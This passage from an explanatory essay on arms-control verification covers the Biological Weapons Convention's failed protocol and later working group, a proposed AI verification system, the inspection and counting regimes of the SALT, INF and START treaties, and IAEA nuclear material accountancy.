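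In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a wider exchange, called the trilateral process. Each country could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow. British and American teams visited several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain. One was a Pfizer property in Indiana, which Russia treated as suspect because the American army had built a germ-weapons factory there during the Second World War.

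The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the process had petered out by about 1996. Western governments still don't know what happened in the main Russian military laboratories after 1992. American drug companies also learned from the visits that an inspection could expose a firm to false accusations, and they brought this concern to the next negotiation.

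### Twenty-one measures and a draft protocol

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts (VEREX) to study whether any kind of verification was scientifically feasible. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the group's September 1993 report, which covered 21 possible measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications and satellite pictures to interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples. The experts concluded that combinations of measures would strengthen the convention, but acknowledged that some of the necessary technology was immature or not yet on sale.

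Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The draft, as Tucker describes it, had three main elements:

| Element | What it would add | How a violator might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory declarations | A list of plants and activities that a state could misuse | Leave a plant off the list |
| Routine visits to declared sites | A check on whether a declaration is plausible | Stop production and clean the tanks |
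| Short-notice investigations of a suspect site, an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak | Access to undeclared sites | Delay access, or claim a peaceful purpose |

The elements were meant to support each other. A government running an illegal programme at a plant could either declare the plant and accept visits, or hide it. If a hidden plant was discovered, the failure to declare it would itself be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the plant was for.

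Negotiators marked disputed wording with square brackets. In the text that the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) was discussing, one sentence on declarations had brackets around the deadline and the word "verification". By 2001 the draft contained more than 1,000 bracketed passages. Some concerned trade, because many developing countries wanted easier access to biotechnology in return for accepting inspections, while exporters wanted to keep the right to refuse sales. That spring the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a 210-page compromise, which needed the approval of all 56 participating countries.

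### The American rejection

The new Bush administration reviewed Tóth's text and found 37 serious problems with it. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the protocol. American officials argued that it would not stop a determined state from acquiring biological weapons but would put legitimate defence research and trade secrets at risk. This is a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off, because inspections would risk exposing honest states' secrets and a violator could probably still avoid detection.

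Revill and colleagues write that the powerful American drug and biotechnology industries feared the theft of commercial information. They quote Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq, who thought that chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" over their role in chemical weapons, which the drug companies did not feel. Other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and most Western delegations had already stopped using the word "verification". Because the United States openly blocked the text, the others did not have to decide on it.

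Trial inspections had tested the American objection that inspectors would expose trade secrets. In the 1990s Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, among others, sent practice teams to vaccine and drug plants. They generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets while still letting inspectors learn a good deal about a site. This weakens the objection about trade secrets, but not the one about effectiveness. The plants' operators had nothing to hide and wanted the exercise to succeed, so the trials could not show how often inspectors would catch a state that was cheating.

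Supporters of the protocol judged it by a different standard. Tucker explains that it was meant to make cheating more complicated and give governments more information about suspicious plants, never to detect violations as reliably as the nuclear and chemical treaties do. Three scholars at the University of Bradford, Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, called the rejection "a huge mistake" within weeks. Critics of the rejection also noted that American negotiators had worked to restrict the visits that Washington now dismissed as too weak.

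The disagreement was largely about whether to compare the protocol with good verification or with none. The Americans were right that a visit that found nothing would prove little, and that a violator could even cite it as evidence of compliance. But they offered no better way to inspect a suspect plant, and the protocol's short-notice investigations would have given other states at least a legal right to ask for access to sites like Biopreparat's. The dispute over Sverdlovsk lasted 13 years partly because no state had that right.

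Some delegations wanted to adopt the protocol without the United States. Tóth decided this made no sense because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. At the review conference that November, the Americans proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from failing outright.

### Voluntary declarations and public accusations

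Since the late 1980s the convention's members have exchanged annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checks the declarations or penalises a state that files nothing. For decades most members did not take part, and the share filing in a given year reached about half only in the early 2020s. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* notes that the declarations also vary in quality. In 2023 the convention had a budget of $2.1 million, which paid for its meetings and a staff of four.

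Governments still accuse each other of violations. The State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* has separate sections on biological activities in China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The report concludes that North Korea has a dedicated national programme for offensive biological weapons, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Outsiders cannot confirm such findings, because the evidence is mostly secret.

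False accusations are also hard to refute. SIPRI describes Russia's charges about Western "biolabs" as a long-standing disinformation campaign. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026) says that Germany failed to file a declaration in 2026 for the first time in 40 years, and cites this to support a Russian claim that Germany runs a military biological programme in Ukraine. A missing declaration is very weak evidence of such a programme, but Germany cannot ask an international inspectorate to check the claim, because the treaty never created one.

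### The working group that began in 2022

In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, Sullivan (2021) urged governments to abandon "all-or-nothing mindsets" and look for practical measures. The 2022 review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, told delegates in a speech transcribed by the United Nations that the conference's main achievement had been to end a 21-year deadlock.

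The group works by consensus, and progress has been slow. Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report by the end of their December 2025 session, according to CBW Events (2025), and on roughly 75 per cent in February 2026. The figure rose to 93.5 per cent in August, including passages agreed only informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These percentages can mislead, because the remaining passages tend to be the hardest and no agreed paragraph counts until every state has accepted the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on the transfer of biological technology, which were also disputed in the 1990s, as still deeply contested.

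Even a successful report would not create inspections. The delegates have agreed in principle that the 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. In February the United States wanted to limit the new group to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty. In August American delegates questioned wording that would let the new group consider "legally-binding" measures. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on almost all the topics it would discuss. The current working group's last session opens on 7 December 2026. Bencini warned in August that if it fails, the whole process could implode.

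### President Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In a Carnegie Endowment article, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised governments to use the political opening without dwelling on the details. This was sensible because American opposition had been a main obstacle to talks on verification for more than two decades.

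The administration supplied few details. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders reports finding no fact sheet or working paper explaining the system. American officials finally held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his closing remarks. According to Zanders, the speakers avoided a question about how to establish that such a system was reliable.

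In his detailed reports on the February and August 2026 sessions, Guthrie records American positions on several paragraphs but no proposal for an AI system. By early December 2026, the announcement had not produced a published design or a negotiating text.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members collect and compare information but could not create a verification regime that they have not agreed to. In a case like Iraq's, a program that compared trade records with declared vaccine production might detect 17 missing tonnes of growth medium sooner than a person would. But it would need accurate trade data and fuller declarations than most states now file, and someone would still have to visit the plant and ask what the medium was for.

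### A failed ban or a useful norm?

The main evidence that the ban failed is that the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while belonging to the treaty. Tucker adds that the number of countries that had or sought such weapons rose from five to roughly a dozen between 1975 and 2002. This count is less certain than the Soviet record because it depends on intelligence estimates. Lists from 2002, for example, usually included Iraq, which had abandoned its programme by then.

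Guthrie considers the convention an "underlying success" because biological weapons never became as widespread as many had feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. No government now openly claims a right to have them. Even the Russian International Affairs Council acknowledges that the treaty has created a powerful stigma. The ban also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds to confront Gorbachev after Pasechnik defected, because Biopreparat would have been lawful without it.

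It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty produced. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. Other states may have avoided such weapons for the same reasons that persuaded Nixon, and Paxton still describes them as unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons. Governments were willing to do without inspections because they believed the weapons had little military value, and that belief would also have kept the weapons rare even without a treaty.

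Governments waited for an inspection system before banning chemical weapons, and did not have a treaty ready to sign until 1993. In the meantime, the superpowers kept tens of thousands of tonnes of them, and Iraq used them extensively against Iran. Armies had always found chemical weapons more useful than biological ones, so the biological ban cannot explain the whole difference. But the comparison makes it harder to argue that negotiators should have insisted on inspections in 1972. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused them, and the likely alternative was no treaty for another twenty years.

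The convention probably did some good as a norm, but it clearly failed to restrain a powerful state that had decided to cheat. The United States could tolerate that failure because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A secret violation would matter more if the banned weapon could give its owner a decisive advantage. Revill and colleagues warn that new gene-editing techniques might overcome some of the limitations that made biological weapons unattractive to armies, which would weaken one of the main reasons for accepting a ban without checks.

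## Missiles: from counting silos by satellite to inspectors at factory gates

Six weeks after the ban on biological weapons opened for signature, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. Each government relied on these weapons to deter the other, so neither was willing to leave them unchecked. But they couldn't count each other's warheads, which were hidden inside the noses of missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), therefore limited launchers, meaning the silos that held land-based missiles and the launch tubes on submarines.

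### What a satellite could count

A silo is a concrete shaft that takes months to build and cannot move, so a satellite that misses it one week can find it the next. Submarines were built at a few shipyards, where analysts could count the hulls in satellite images, and they knew how many missile tubes each class had.

Missiles were much harder to count than silos, because a state could store spares in any large shed. Watching the factories did not help either, according to Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), a study for the US Congress. Outsiders could see raw materials arriving and shifts changing, but they could not tell what a plant made unless they saw the product leave or had someone inside. Lowenthal concludes that SALT limited launchers partly because the two sides could monitor them.

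The agreement banned new silos after 1 July 1972. It gave no totals for silos, but the United States had 1,054 and estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction. The United States could have up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to scrap an older launcher for every tube it added above its existing 656 or 740. Satellites could see the scrapping, because crews blew up silos and filled them with dirt, and removed tubes by cutting that section out of the submarine.

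In Article V, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. This in effect legalised their spying on each other from space. But the article did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so.

The agreement was weaker on missile size. The two sides agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but they could not settle on a definition of a "heavy" missile. The American delegation announced its own, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviets later fitted the SS-19, which was much bigger than the missile it replaced, into modified silos, and American critics said this violated the spirit of the agreement.

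### More warheads on each missile

A launcher limit controls the number of warheads only if each missile carries a fixed number, because a silo counts as one launcher whether its missile has one warhead or ten. By 1972 the United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. These warheads are known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). After the rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring platform called a bus turns and releases them one by one.

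The totals below combine the declared or estimated launchers with Pentagon estimates of all long-range nuclear weapons, including those on bombers.

| | Missile launchers, 1972 | Missile launchers, 1979 | Warheads and bombs, 1972 | Warheads and bombs, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 5,700 | about 9,200 |
| Soviet Union | about 2,358 | 2,348 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

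Both sides kept to the launcher limits while their arsenals grew by thousands of weapons. By 1982, according to Lowenthal, each had about 7,500 warheads on ballistic missiles alone.

The difficulty of counting warheads only partly explains why the agreement allowed MIRVs. A new multiple-warhead missile needed flight tests, and each side could watch the other's. The Mershon Center paper describes how radars and satellites tracked the bus, the part of the missile that releases the warheads, and how its movements revealed the number of warheads. A ban on such tests would have been fairly easy to monitor if the two governments had agreed to it before either finished testing.

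The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on MIRVs, missiles whose warheads can each hit a different target, in 1970. The Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which they had little reason to expect Moscow to accept. The Soviets proposed to ban production, which nobody could check from outside, but not the tests they still needed to catch up. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that governments often use arms control to gain an advantage as well as to make war less likely. The United States wanted to keep its lead in MIRVs. Verification determined what the agreement counted, but military interests help to explain why it left MIRVs unrestricted.

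The launcher limits left extra warheads as one of the main legal ways to expand a missile force. But they did not start the growth in warheads, since the American programme was older than the agreement.

### SALT II's partial repair

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250. Up to 1,200 of the launchers could hold missiles with MIRVs, and up to 820 of those could be on land.

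Since satellites could not see into closed silos, the negotiators agreed to count missiles by type. If a missile had ever flown with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried a single warhead. If a type of launcher had been tested with such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too. American officials summed this up as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had single-warhead missiles in silos that looked like those of nearby MIRVed missiles. The treaty counted all the silos there as MIRVed.

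In other cases the negotiators agreed to change weapons so that satellites could check them. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft built on the frame of a heavy bomber, and it promised to give them visible features that showed they could not carry out a bomber's mission. SALT II also tightened the rule on silos by limiting the increase in volume to 32 per cent, which is what a 15 per cent increase in width alone would give (1.15²). A 15 per cent increase in both width and depth would add about 52 per cent (1.15³).

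The treaty also limited each existing type of land-based missile to the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests, which was already high. A Soviet force of 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and 512 SS-19s with six each would have filled the limit of 820 MIRVed launchers on land and carried 6,152 warheads. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments largely followed its limits until 1986.

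Reagan wanted to limit warheads directly. In 1982 he proposed a ceiling of 5,000 on ballistic missiles, with no more than 2,500 of them on land. Without inspectors, the safest way to count was to assume that every missile carried its tested maximum. Lowenthal worked out what that would do to the forces of the time:

| Missile | Number deployed | Warheads actually carried | Warheads counted at the tested maximum |
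|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| Poseidon (US, submarine) | 320 | 2,880–3,200 | 4,480 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

Under this rule, the Minuteman III force alone would have exceeded the limit for land-based missiles. Both sides would have had to scrap many missiles and would have had reason to load the rest fully with warheads, since each counted as full anyway. Lowenthal warned that a small number of heavily loaded missiles would make a tempting target for a first strike. A rule meant to make verification easier could therefore have made a crisis more dangerous. The alternative was to let inspectors look at the missiles, but he doubted that either government would accept this.

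### Why a complete ban was easier to check

Five years later both governments accepted inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The main Soviet weapon was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. The main American weapons were the Pershing II and a cruise missile, both based in Western Europe.

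Until the summer of 1987 the two sides had planned to keep 100 warheads each on such missiles outside Europe. Under that plan, the Soviet Union could have legally kept training crews, making spare parts and test-firing SS-20s. An American analyst who spotted an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was permitted. Under a complete ban, any missile that remained after the deadline for destruction was a violation, and so was any test flight. A state might still hide some missiles, but it could not openly test or practise with them. Harold Brown had told the Senate in 1979 that a new missile needed 20 to 30 tests before anyone could rely on it.

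A total ban leaves less room for error than a limit, but the risk of hidden SS-20s was tolerable. Soviet long-range missiles could already reach every target that an SS-20 could, and the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons to respond with.

### How the INF inspections worked

The two governments first exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and support site covered by the treaty, with locations and site diagrams. They then updated the lists every six months, and inspectors compared the lists with what they found at the sites.

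| Inspection | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect in June 1988 | Check the initial lists |
| Elimination | During the three years allowed for destruction | Watch crews burn, crush or blow up missiles |
| Close-out | After a site stopped missile work | Confirm that the work had ended |
| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five | Look for banned missiles at current and former sites |
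| Continuous | For up to 13 years | Watch the gates of one plant in each country |

For short-notice visits, a team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there. Each side could make up to 185 such visits over the 13 years. American teams visited more than a hundred Soviet sites during the baseline inspections alone. But inspectors could go only to sites on the lists. The United States had given up its demand for wider access partly to protect its own secrets.

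By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, for a total of 2,692. The treaty removed a class of missile but did not require either side to destroy any nuclear explosives. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear explosive and the guidance system.

### The gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union was still allowed to build the SS-25, a long-range missile with one warhead. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, and the same plant, at Votkinsk, had assembled both. Finished missiles left the plant in sealed canisters. Satellite images could show a canister on a railway wagon but not which missile was inside.

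The negotiators' answer was portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch everything that leaves a factory without going inside. Up to 30 American inspectors lived near the plant, watched its gates around the clock and patrolled its perimeter. They could stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and measure its load. If the load was a missile canister, they could use an X-ray scanner to check the second stage, where the two missiles differed. They could also require up to eight canisters a year to be opened. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent several missiles out unscanned during an argument over how to operate the new scanner, but the two sides soon settled the dispute.

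Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a rocket plant at Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the Pershing II. The United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the monitoring at Magna served mainly to make the arrangement reciprocal.

Inspectors could also confuse the two missiles at their bases, because the Soviet Union moved SS-25s into some former SS-20 bases. Inspectors there used radiation detectors, because the SS-20's three warheads gave off more neutrons than the SS-25's one. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile garages at a base and display the launchers for satellites.

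Portal monitoring solved the problem that Lowenthal had described in 1982, because inspectors could now see what came out of the factory. It revealed little else, since they never saw the production line. But it covered only the declared plant, so the United States had to rely on its intelligence agencies to find any secret factory.

### Counting the warheads on a single missile

START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. Each missile counted as carrying the number of warheads declared for its type, such as three for a Minuteman III and ten for an SS-18, so the treaty still did not count warheads directly. Negotiators could use these realistic figures instead of the tested maximum because inspectors could check individual missiles at random. Inspectors also stayed at Votkinsk, where they now watched for mobile long-range missiles.

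New START, signed in 2010, went further and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers for a rapid expansion.

Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, like a serial number. When one moved to another base, went in for repair or was retired, its owner had to notify the other side and update a shared database. Inspectors could then check a missile's number against its recorded history.

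Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile. The hosts exposed the missile's front section but covered the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the hosts said one of the covered objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

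If one missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead, ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Thirty checks over three years would have a 96 per cent chance. A few overloaded missiles could easily go unnoticed, but they would hardly change the balance between forces of this size. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023.

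New START still used a stand-in for the number of bomber weapons, counting each bomber as one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers, but the bombers added only a few dozen warheads to the total limited by the treaty. Warheads in storage did not count. The treaty also ended portal monitoring. Russia instead had to give notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory, which was less intrusive but gave American inspectors no independent check at the gate.

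### Three accusations

Shortly after SALT I, American satellites spotted what looked like new silos under construction in the Soviet Union, which would have breached the ban. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists them among the alleged Soviet violations. When the Americans raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission, Soviet officials said the structures were underground launch-control posts. Further intelligence persuaded the Americans that this was true, and they dropped the complaint.

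The second accusation was well founded. A companion treaty of 1972 restricted anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. It required each country to place new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could also help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration declared it a violation and refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the ABM treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it.

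Russia never gave up the third weapon, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. The INF Treaty let a party test sea- and air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even at ranges forbidden for ground-launched missiles. According to American intelligence, Russia used this exception to test the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 km, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at shorter range. Each kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 km.

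Inspectors could not help settle the question because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States made its accusation public in 2014. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's canister, but a stationary canister proves little about the missile's range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile.

### What happens after a violation comes to light

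*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think-tank, presents the arms-control record as a century of misplaced trust. Dodge argues that the United States obeys even the spirit of its agreements, while its adversaries ignore terms that become inconvenient. In the foreword, Keith Payne argues that Washington is reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

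The case of the 9M729 supports much of this criticism. American officials pressed Russia for years, in private and in public, without stopping the missile. Detecting a violation in time to respond, as the American test requires, is of little use if no response follows. Brown's double bind depends on getting caught being politically damaging, and here the damage was evidently too small to deter Russia.

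But Dodge's account of how adversaries behave is too sweeping. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that it also corrected the Krasnoyarsk violation and then complied with the ABM Treaty. In his account, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was complying with it.

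Perkovich thinks secret cheating can be a sign that the military balance has shifted since a treaty was signed, though he does not excuse it. Russia may have come to think the balance had shifted since the INF Treaty was signed. When the balance has shifted, the parties might save an agreement by adjusting it, but a government that renegotiates after each breach may encourage the next one.

The United States had few good ways to respond to the 9M729. If it stayed in the treaty, it would be bound by a restriction that Russia was evading, and if it left, Russia would be free to deploy such missiles openly. The Krasnoyarsk case suggests that pressure works better when the violator wants something else. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty and better relations, so giving up an unfinished radar was worth it to him. In 2019 the United States had nothing comparable to offer that Russia seemed to want,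 and better sensors would not have changed that.

### The end of New START

The two sides agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The inspections never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. It demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and that Britain and France join future talks.

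Russia also stopped exchanging data. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported in March that a senior Russian diplomat said the halt included notices of missile tests. Moscow then clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own treaty data in return.

American officials then had to judge Russian compliance mainly from satellites and other intelligence. They found no large-scale activity above the limits. For 2024 they reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Officials could still use satellites to confirm that Russia had not greatly enlarged its force, but not to determine whether it was a few warheads over the limit. Inspections and data exchanges had helped to answer that kind of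 question.

Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to DW (2026), Trump that day called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said that it was "being grossly violated". The charge of violation fits Russia's refusal to allow inspections better than it fits the warhead numbers. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes the American position as a demand for an agreement that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

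No binding agreement has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, and that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms-control talks. Xi's omission may be a small opening, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders gave no timetable.

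Both countries could now expand their deployed arsenals quickly by putting stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines within months, and Russia about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both loaded every missile and bomber to the maximum, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The federation considers this highly unlikely, partly because a fully loaded submarine gives commanders fewer options.

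The federation also thinks inspectors are implausible in the near future, so it points to a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", under which states would use satellites to count missile launchers and track bombers. This would revive much of the 1972 method with better cameras, but satellite images still cannot show how many warheads are inside a closed missile.

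## Inspecting whole industries: nuclear material and chemicals

Under the missile treaties, inspectors visited military bases and a few factories. Nuclear fuel and dangerous chemicals are mostly held by civilian industry, and a state could make weapons from either in plants that look ordinary. Inspectors therefore check the civilian industries under two treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 for nuclear material and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 for chemicals.

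Under the 1968 treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their nuclear weapons. Every other member promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. The five nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions about these five countries covered only material in "selected facilities". India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, also have only particular items under safeguards. The most thorough inspections therefore take place in countries without nuclear weapons.

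### How much material, and how soon

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise the share. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture. Critics think they are too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and later designers could use less.

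The agency also has to find a loss before the state can use the material. The glossary estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the agency's corresponding goals for how quickly to detect a loss.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
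|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that took metal could have the parts ready weeks before the agency expected to notice. But the estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and intelligence services could spot that work.

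### Balancing the books

The agency's basic method is material accountancy, which works much like a shop's annual stocktaking. The operator of a plant keeps records of what comes in and goes out, and from time to time measures everything on the premises. The gap between the records and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (P<sub>B</sub> + X − Y) − P<sub>E</sub>

- P<sub>B</sub> is the measured stock at the beginning of the period.
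- X is everything added, and Y is everything removed.
- P<sub>E</sub> is the measured stock at the end.

The part in brackets is the book balance. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, its book balance is 600 kg. If the operator can find only 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for.

At most power reactors the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that an inspector can count, so the figure should be zero. Material at a reprocessing plant is much harder to account for. The plant chops up used fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium, which moves through the equipment as liquid and powder. Some plutonium sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. The glossary puts the expected error in a year's balance at 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for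 stored waste.

One per cent sounds small, but at a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, it means a typical error (one standard deviation) of 80 kg. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg, or 1.645 standard deviations. For a 95 per cent chance of crossing that line, the true loss has to be larger by the same amount again. This gives the formula that Lyman quotes:

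E = 3.29 × δ × A

- E is the smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal.
- δ is the relative error, here 0.01.
- A is the amount handled between stocktakings, here 8,000 kg.

The answer is about 263 kg, enough for roughly 33 bombs by the agency's own measure.

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance that the accounts raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

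A thief who took one bomb's worth would be barely more likely to set off an alarm than an honest operator. Lyman argues that the agency should accept more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. But even if inspectors accepted a false alarm in one year out of five, the smallest loss they could reliably detect would still be about 200 kg.

Taking stock more often helps more. A monthly balance would cover about 667 kg, for which the formula gives 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and the operator might have to stop the plant and empty its pipes every month. The 1 per cent figure also comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better.

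Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the plutonium industry. He was revisiting a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had estimated 246 kg for a large reprocessing plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan. The agency had once used the formula as an official goal but later dropped it. Lyman suspected that dropping it helped to hide an embarrassing result, while others saw the change as an attempt to set a stricter standard.

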